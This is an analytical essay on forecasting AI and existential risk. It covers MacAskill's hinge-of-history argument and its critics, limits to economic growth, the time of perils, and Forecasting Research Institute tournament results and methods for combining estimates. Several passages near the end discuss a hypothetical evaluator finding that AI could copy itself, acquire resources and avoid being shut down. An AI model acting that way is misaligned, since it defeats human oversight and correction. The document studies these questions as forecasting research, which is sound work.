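By an influential time, MacAskill means one when a given amount of money or effort, spent directly on doing good, can be expected to achieve a lot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

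1. Civilisation may last for a vast number of centuries and include a vast number of people.
2. Only one century can be the most influential, and only a few people can be among the most influential.
3. Before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live.
4. If the future is vast, the prior probability that we are among the most influential people is therefore tiny.
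5. Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome such a prior, and nobody has it.

The third premise is the self-sampling assumption, which works well in ordinary cases. For example, if you know nothing else about a Scot, the chance that she is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

The fifth premise depends on how evidence changes a probability. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries, the prior odds that ours is the most influential are 1 to 9,999, so it takes a ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds. A ratio of 100, which statisticians may call decisive, raises the probability only from 0.01% to 1%. MacAskill notes that a medical trial just reaching the usual standard of significance has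 a ratio of around 3. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than a good trial.

Counting people instead of centuries can make the claim look far less likely. If 10 billion people are born in each of the 10,000 centuries, there will be 100 trillion people in all.

| Claim | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ours is the most influential of 10,000 centuries | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |
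| You are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | About 100 million |
| You are among the 10 billion most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |

The second claim has a lower prior because it picks out a much smaller group, a million people instead of a whole century's worth. The last row shows that the change of unit did not lower the prior.

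Evidence can justify believing something that had a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but someone who sees the cards should still believe what they see. If the cards are in perfect order, though, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that believing your own century is decisive is like seeing the ordered pack, because people's tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever is in front of them offers a ready alternative explanation.

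Early Christians, people who lived through the Reformation and people who fought in the world wars could all have found good reasons to think their own time was decisive. MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), supposes that such reasons turn up in one ordinary century out of every hundred. Finding them today is then at most 100 times as likely if this century is decisive as if it is ordinary. If they turn up in one ordinary century out of every ten, the ratio is at most 10.

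### Should the prior favour early times?

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to treating all centuries alike. Some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out all later dates. Ord therefore wanted a prior that declines over time. One option is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives this century a 1 in 2,002 chance of bringing such an event, because *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 2,000 centuries without one. Ord preferred a variant that gives 1 in 4,002.

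He then counted people instead of centuries. By his estimate, about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so this century accounts for roughly a twentieth of human experience so far. That raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred variant. This change of unit makes the claim about a hundred times more likely.

MacAskill objects that Ord's answer is very sensitive to the choice of reference class. Counting from the beginning of farming leaves only about 100 centuries, and Laplace's rule then gives 1 in 102. He adds that the same rule would have given the first person who ever lived an even chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord replies that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. That seems a good answer for extinction. But Ord's figure is the chance that a decisive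 event happens, which differs from the chance that people alive now can influence the future more than anyone else.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different problem with MacAskill's version of the claim that this century is decisive, which assumes a vast future. People who make the claim often do so because they think this century could be the last. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

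Allowing for an early end greatly raises the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that it is the first of 10,000. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the prior is 10% plus 90% of 1 in 10,000, or just over 10%. In general, a forecaster has to average 1/*N* over the possible numbers of centuries, *N*. Dividing one by the average *N*, which is about 9,000 here, would wrongly give a prior of about 1 in 9,000.

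Mogensen's correction shows that a long potential future is no argument against a high risk of extinction. It is less helpful to someone who expects humanity to survive this century and then flourish for millions of years, because they would still have to explain why this century, out of so many, is especially important.

### Evidence that the present is unusual

Part of the explanation may be that we live so early. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single group can affect the whole of civilisation, and the economy is growing unusually fast. MacAskill accepts both as strong evidence that our time is unusually influential. He says that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

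Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, the prior for any one century is 1 in 10 million, so a fairly simple observation about growth has raised the probability 10,000-fold. Evidence this strong is apparently easier to find than the comparison with medical trials suggests.

*The outside-view argument*, a comment on MacAskill's post, points out that it shouldn't matter whether someone builds our earliness into the prior or treats it as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 10 billion most influential people are all among the first 100 billion people. Someone who knows she is among the first 100 billion then has at least a 1% chance of being one of the most influential, however many people come later.

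MacAskill replies that none of this distinguishes our century from the next few thousand years. He also expects later people to be more influential, because knowledge keeps growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how to reduce the risk from asteroids. Such a person would have done better to leave money to us, and perhaps we should leave ours to people who know more. At a 5% return after inflation, money would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

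Mogensen notes that this argument relies on the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us. That would also make us special, so by MacAskill's own method the claim should start with a low prior.

### Most influential, or dangerous enough to matter

In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill cites this as an example of people overrating their own time. But Qin did unify China, and dynasties ruled there for more than two thousand years. Li Si was right that his moment mattered, and if he was wrong, it was only about how it compared with all the others.

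The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose each of the next ten centuries brings a 10% risk of extinction. No century is more dangerous than the others, yet humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving all ten. A person who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction hasn't claimed that this century is the most important ever, so the tiny prior for that claim is no reason to lower her estimate. A century could also be very dangerous without being influential in MacAskill's sense, if a catastrophe were coming and nobody could do anything about it.

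MacAskill's first answer is that some stories about AI do imply the stronger claim. If the first superintelligent system would determine everything that happens afterwards, its arrival is the most important event in history, and anyone who finds that hard to believe should doubt the story too. His second answer is that if a more influential time is coming, altruists should save their resources for it, though savings are useful only if somebody survives to spend them. In his earlier post, MacAskill also allows that even a 0.1% chance that we live at the hinge of history might justify investing heavily in the work that would be best if we do.

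### Growth that cannot last

Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, approached the long view from the other side. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he argued that growth of a few per cent a year, which most people regard as normal, can't be normal for long. The argument, which he took from Robin Hanson's blog, goes like this:

1. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.
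2. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
3. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could have travelled beyond it in that time.
4. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's whole world economy.

Farming began more than 8,200 years ago, so 8,200 years isn't long even by the standards of human history. Karnofsky also cites a calculation in which growth in energy use reaches a limit sooner. At 2.3% growth a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

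Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* responds to some readers who argued that growing creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material. Although value may not depend on atoms in any simple way, a civilisation that got as much value from every atom as people now get from the whole world would have changed too radically to count as business as usual.

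Karnofsky sees three main possibilities for economic growth: it could fade away, speed up until it reaches its limits, or end in a catastrophe. Even explosive growth would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. Today's growth rate is unusual in the long run whichever of these happens. Unless growth reverses and recovers many times, there can be only about 80 more centuries of growth this fast.

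This doesn't show that the change will come soon. Another 500 years of 2% growth would make the economy about 20,000 times as large, still far below the limit. *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* describes the natural reaction, which is that the matter can wait a few thousand years. The argument also doesn't show that AI will be the cause, since growth could slow gradually as birth rates fall.

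Two calculations that use no evidence about AI give very different chances that fast growth will end this century. If fast growth must end within 82 centuries and each is equally likely to be the last, the chance for this one is 1.2%. Laplace's rule instead bases the estimate on how long fast growth has already lasted. After about two centuries of it, the rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that it ends in the next.

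### A time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might go through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. People who apply this idea to humanity claim that existential risk is high now and that it will later fall to a very low level. The second claim gets less attention, but the case for treating risk reduction as overwhelmingly important depends on it.

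Thorstad (2022) showed in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if every century has the same risk of extinction and is equally valuable, removing this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity will survive four centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all the risk from this century only would raise the average to five. At a risk of 1% a century, it would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because when risk is high, there is more danger to remove but less future to save.

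If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, a higher risk per century reduces the value of making this century safe. For example, if this century is worth one unit, the next two, the third three, and so on, making this century safe is worth 100 units at a risk of 1% per century, but only 5 at 20%.

A time of perils reverses this result, even if each century is worth only one unit. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, making this century safe adds about 2,000 centuries on average. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, the gain is only about 270 centuries.

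Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, calls the time of perils a questionable empirical assumption. One reason to expect risk to fall is that people will settle other planets. According to *Summary*, an outline of the paper, Thorstad replies that settlement would probably not help against the most worrying dangers, such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI. MacAskill agrees about AI, because a superintelligent system that could kill everyone on one planet could probably reach a second. Ord put existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two thirds of it from misaligned AI. On those figures, the risk would still be around 10% even if settlement removed every other danger.

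Others expect technology to make people safer on Earth. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that the danger will probably last only a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. The most direct argument, which a reader put to Thorstad, is that an AI capable of killing people on other planets could also greatly reduce the other risks if it shared human aims. Thorstad, who had set such arguments aside, replied that this made it very important to get the claims about AI right. The reader's argument is plausible, but it holds only if AI is both extremely powerful and safely under control, and a forecaster can't assume control when estimating the risk of losing it.

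Doubt about the time of perils lowers the value of reducing risk but does not eliminate it. In the example above, if there is a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%, making this century safe is still worth about 200 extra centuries. Thorstad's point is strongest against people who think a high risk today is enough to make reducing it valuable. It concerns the value of preventing a catastrophe, so it gives no reason to think one less likely.

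### Williams on default scepticism

A more modest suspicion doesn't depend on assumptions about the distant future. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, considers the view that within a few years AI will automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than people, and transform the world soon afterwards. That would be the largest and fastest change in human history. Such changes are rare, so Williams starts from what he calls default scepticism and asks for extraordinary evidence.

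A prior based on past transformations is easier to defend than MacAskill's, because it doesn't depend on millions of future centuries that may never come. It still doesn't justify dismissing the view that this century is decisive. If someone starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 for such a transformation this century and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability rises to about 9%. The transformation would still be unlikely, but that probability is far too high for a government to ignore.

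Williams thinks the evidence is substantial. He points to the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude. Williams remains broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he says that none of their arguments is conclusive. They therefore have to allow that their opponents might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

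His other reason is that the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They are reasons to think that AI will improve itself more slowly, that its abilities will be more uneven and that society will take longer to change. A sceptic who expects such systems in thirty years rather than three still has to think about who will control them.

Speed matters a great deal, though. Someone who predicted in 1900 that machines would replace most American farm workers would have been right, but the change took most of a century, so many of the workers' children had time to find other jobs.

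## What forecasting records say about choosing and combining frames

Forecasters of AI risk use different frames, meaning different reference classes and timescales. Nobody can yet score their estimates for 2100, but some of them have also made short-range forecasts, many of which can now be scored. The results help somewhat in choosing between frames, and help more in deciding how to combine them.

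### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

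Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. This may be partly because the two sides were looking at different stretches of history. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because someone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always predicted to be about 30 years away.

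The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the format had less effect on the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

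No one can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organizers also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That is weak evidence that the risks are low, because a person can know what other forecasters think without knowing what will happen.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

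| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A likelihood ratio calculated from these figures measures how much more probable the four results were on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. All four happened for much the same reason, that language models improved faster than people expected, so it is safer to treat them as closer to a single result, with a ratio of two to four. If they were independent, the ratio would be the product of the experts' probabilities divided by the product of the superforecasters', or about 65.

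Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million by the superforecasters and 0.60 million by the experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress, or every forecast toward slower progress, would have improved the forecasts in one field and worsened them in the other.

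Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success is a good reason to start a three-year forecast from the trend, but a much weaker reason to start a forecast for 2100 that way, because many more things could interrupt the trend by then.

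The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates of risk. This isn't very surprising, since people who disagree about 2100 may agree about the next few years. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the period, gives it less than a 1% chance over any three years. Sceptics and worried forecasters both expected to reach 2025 safely, so reaching it is almost no evidence for either view.

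### Concerned and sceptical forecasters over a thousand years

In the institute's 2023 project, the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group nearly closed when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale. A survey in the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, can be used to separate the effect of the longer period from that of the wider set of harms.

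| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider harms, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider harms, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider harms within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because the median answers to separate questions need not be consistent with one another.

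Counting more kinds of harm, while still stopping at 2100, cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to 4.6. Extending the period to a thousand years then cuts it to 1.3. Most of the convergence in the ratio therefore comes from the wider set of harms. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 20 to 27 when more harms are counted and shrinks to 10 when the period is extended, so all of the convergence comes from the longer period. Although the groups' estimates are closer over a thousand years, they disagree about timing. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, and the sceptics expected most of it afterwards. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

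The groups also disagreed about which outcome needed explaining. Many sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of events to go wrong, while many concerned participants thought survival would require a long series of events to go right. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of happening, the risk of extinction is about 8% when extinction requires all five, and about 92% when survival does. A forecaster can therefore reverse the answer just by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

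At least one participant changed an estimate because of a reference class. This person, from the concerned group, had been thinking about how *Homo sapiens* drove other human species extinct, and lowered their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record was less bleak than expected.

Most people changed their minds very little, and Rosenberg and colleagues found few events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. The most promising was a finding by METR, or a similar evaluator, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether an evaluator had found this would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. A burst of economic growth would not settle the disagreement either. The concerned group's median chance of world growth above 15% in some year by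 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk and four thought it would make no difference. Some of the eight reasoned that people must be controlling AI fairly well if they can get so much useful work out of it.

### Timelines in 2026

By 2026, superforecasters had stopped predicting later dates for advanced AI than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

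Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Quoting 2050 without that assumption overstates the experts' confidence, because their figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by then and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

Experts on the same panel gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI would have changed society on a scale at least comparable to agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Their medians for AGI imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the panel apparently thought that AI might transform the world without meeting such a demanding definition of AGI.

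Wording had an even larger effect in a 2023 survey discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, but that alone probably doesn't account for the 69-year difference.

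One of the 2026 panel's forecasts was almost reached while the survey was still open. On April 20, the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time was one that takes a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On May 8, METR announced a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts may not have had any trend in mind, but their forecast matches METR's trend since 2019, which is much slower than its more recent one.

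People who follow AI closely have also revised their forecasts in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, forecasters mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again at the beginning of 2026. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but readers should check when the forecaster made each one.

### Averaging frames that disagree

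Suppose a forecaster has three frames for the same event. The first implies a 1% chance, the second 10% and the third 50%. She thinks the first has a 50% chance of being the right way to look at the problem, the second 30% and the third 20%. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.5%

To see why this makes sense, imagine 100 worlds that look the same to her. The first frame is right in 50 of them, and the event happens in half a world on average. The second is right in 30, and the event happens in three of those. The third is right in 20, and the event happens in ten of those. The event therefore happens in 13.5 of the 100 worlds, and in nearly three quarters of those, the frame she trusts least is right.

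Another method is to pool the odds geometrically. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, 10% is 1 to 9, and 50% is 1 to 1. She raises each to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

(1/99)^0.5 × (1/9)^0.3 × 1^0.2 ≈ 0.052

Odds of 0.052 to 1 equal a probability of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method, with equal weights, to combine the estimates of two opponents who gave the METR finding a 15% and a 31.5% chance. It gave 22.2%, while a simple average would have given 23.3%. The choice of method makes little difference when estimates are that close, but for the three frames it changes the answer by a factor of almost three.

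Geometric pooling is very sensitive to extreme confidence. If the first frame implied 0.0001% instead of 1%, the weighted average would fall only from 13.5% to 13%, but the geometrically pooled figure would fall from 5% to 0.05%. If it implied exactly zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever the other frames implied. Two of the sceptics in 2023 finished on 0.0001%. One of them admitted to arguing endlessly in private about how many zeroes to put after the decimal point, and to settling on an answer with very little logic. It would be strange to let a number chosen that way outweigh everything else.

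A weighted average is usually the better way to combine competing frames. If AI will turn out to be either a tool or an independent rival, and the forecaster doesn't know which, she should average her risk estimates for the two cases, weighting each by how likely that case is. Pooling the odds is more suitable when several people make imperfect judgments about the same question from much the same evidence.

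Neither method provides the weights, so the forecaster has to choose them by judgment, as Davidson did in his forecast of AGI. Giving every frame the same weight still requires judgment about what counts as a separate frame. With equal weights, the three frames average 20%. If the forecaster splits the first one into two versions that both imply 1%, the average of the four drops to 15.5%, although she has learned nothing. Frames that rely on the same data or assumption should share a single weight.

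### Changing the weights

The forecaster can adjust her weights after an event that was more likely under some frames than others. Suppose an intermediate event occurs that had a 5% chance under the first frame, 20% under the second and 60% under the third. She multiplies each frame's weight by the event's chance under that frame, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the new weights add up to one.

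| Frame | Chance of the final event | Old weight | Chance of the intermediate event | Weight × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| Second | 10% | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 | 0.29 |
| Third | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.120 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.205 | 1 |

The new weighted average is about 32%. If the intermediate event had not happened by its deadline, the same calculation would have given 8.6%. The rise is larger than the fall because she had given the event only a 20.5% chance overall, and 20.5% of 32% plus 79.5% of 8.6% comes back to 13.5%. If a forecaster expects her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

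This calculation changes only the weights and assumes that, within each frame, the intermediate event doesn't affect the chance of the final one. That assumption is wrong for many events. For example, a concerned participant in the 2023 project would have raised their estimate from 22.9% to 30.5% on learning of the METR finding. The forecaster then has to change both the weights and the estimates.

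We could try this on the tournament, where the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% average 1.7% with equal weights. If the AI results count as a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, the experts' weight rises to about 71% and the average to 2.2%. If all four results count as independent, the experts' weight rises to 98% and the average to almost 3%. Neither adjustment can raise the average above 3%, the higher of the two estimates. Even the smaller adjustment may be too large, because it assumes that people who foresaw faster progress in AI were right about its dangers for the same reason.

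### Should a forecaster give one number?

Some people prefer not to combine frames. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using forecasts to construct scenarios, as military planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also recommends naming in advance the observable events that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. METR estimated in November that AI could complete projects of about one working week with a 50% success rate, which was already getting close to that threshold.

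Reporting a single number also hides disagreement that could affect a decision. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10%. If every frame implied 13.5%, a government should adopt the measure now. If the 13.5% comes from frames that imply 1%, 10% and 50%, the government may do better to wait and see whether the intermediate event happens, if waiting is safe and has no other large drawback. The estimate will then be either 32%, which justifies the measure, or 8.6%, which doesn't.

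But scenarios without probabilities are little help in deciding how much to spend on each, and a government still has to decide whether to adopt the measure. In this example the decision depends on how the estimates are combined, since the weighted average is above the threshold and the pooled odds are below it. A forecaster should therefore publish the estimate from each frame, the weights and the method, along with the combined estimate. Readers who disagree with the weights can then substitute their own.

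### Five tests of a frame

Weighting frames will always be partly a matter of judgment, but past forecasting errors suggest five questions to ask about a frame before relying on it heavily.

1. **Did the forecaster choose it before knowing what answer it would give?** The lull in large wars looks more significant if the count begins in 1940, just after the outbreak of the deadliest war on record, and AI progress looks fastest between two well-chosen models. A forecaster who can't choose blind can try several start dates and classes and publish all the results. The simple rules in the tournament had an advantage here, because "extend the current trend" leaves fairly little to choose.

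2. **Do its members share the cause of the outcome?** Road projects run over budget largely because planners are optimistic, and a new road has planners too. By contrast, someone who infers from steam engines and electric motors that AI will be safe has to assume that AI, like them, will have no aims of its own. This test also gives people a way to argue about the reference class problem, since they can look for evidence about causes.

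3. **Does its window cover a period in which the same causes were at work, or else account for the change?** The 1960 formula for world population fitted centuries of data and then failed when birth rates fell. A short window isn't automatically safer, because it may contain nothing but a temporary burst. If the causes changed partway through, the forecaster needs to say what changed and how long the new conditions will last.

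4. **Could the record have contained the bad outcome?** Davidson's list of successful technologies would look the same however many fields had failed, so it can't show how often they fail. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural dangers, even though nobody would be left to record an extinction, but a few safe years with advanced AI are little evidence that the risk is low.

5. **Has anyone used it to make intermediate predictions that other people can score?** The predictions have to differ from those of rival frames. If two frames both imply a 95% chance that next year will pass safely, a safe year leaves their weights unchanged.

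These tests don't produce weights automatically, and a frame can pass for one question and fail for another. Failing the fourth test is especially damaging to a claim that a risk is low. Failing the fifth is no evidence that a frame is wrong, but it leaves no reason to give the frame more weight than it started with.

More of the forecasts will come due in 2030. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's median forecast was a 25% chance of the METR finding by the end of 2030, and the sceptics' was 1%. Someone who starts by giving the two views equal weight should raise the weight on the concerned view to 96% if the finding comes. If it doesn't, that weight should fall only to 43%, because the concerned group also thought the finding would probably not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether being right about 2030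 is a good reason to trust someone about 2100.
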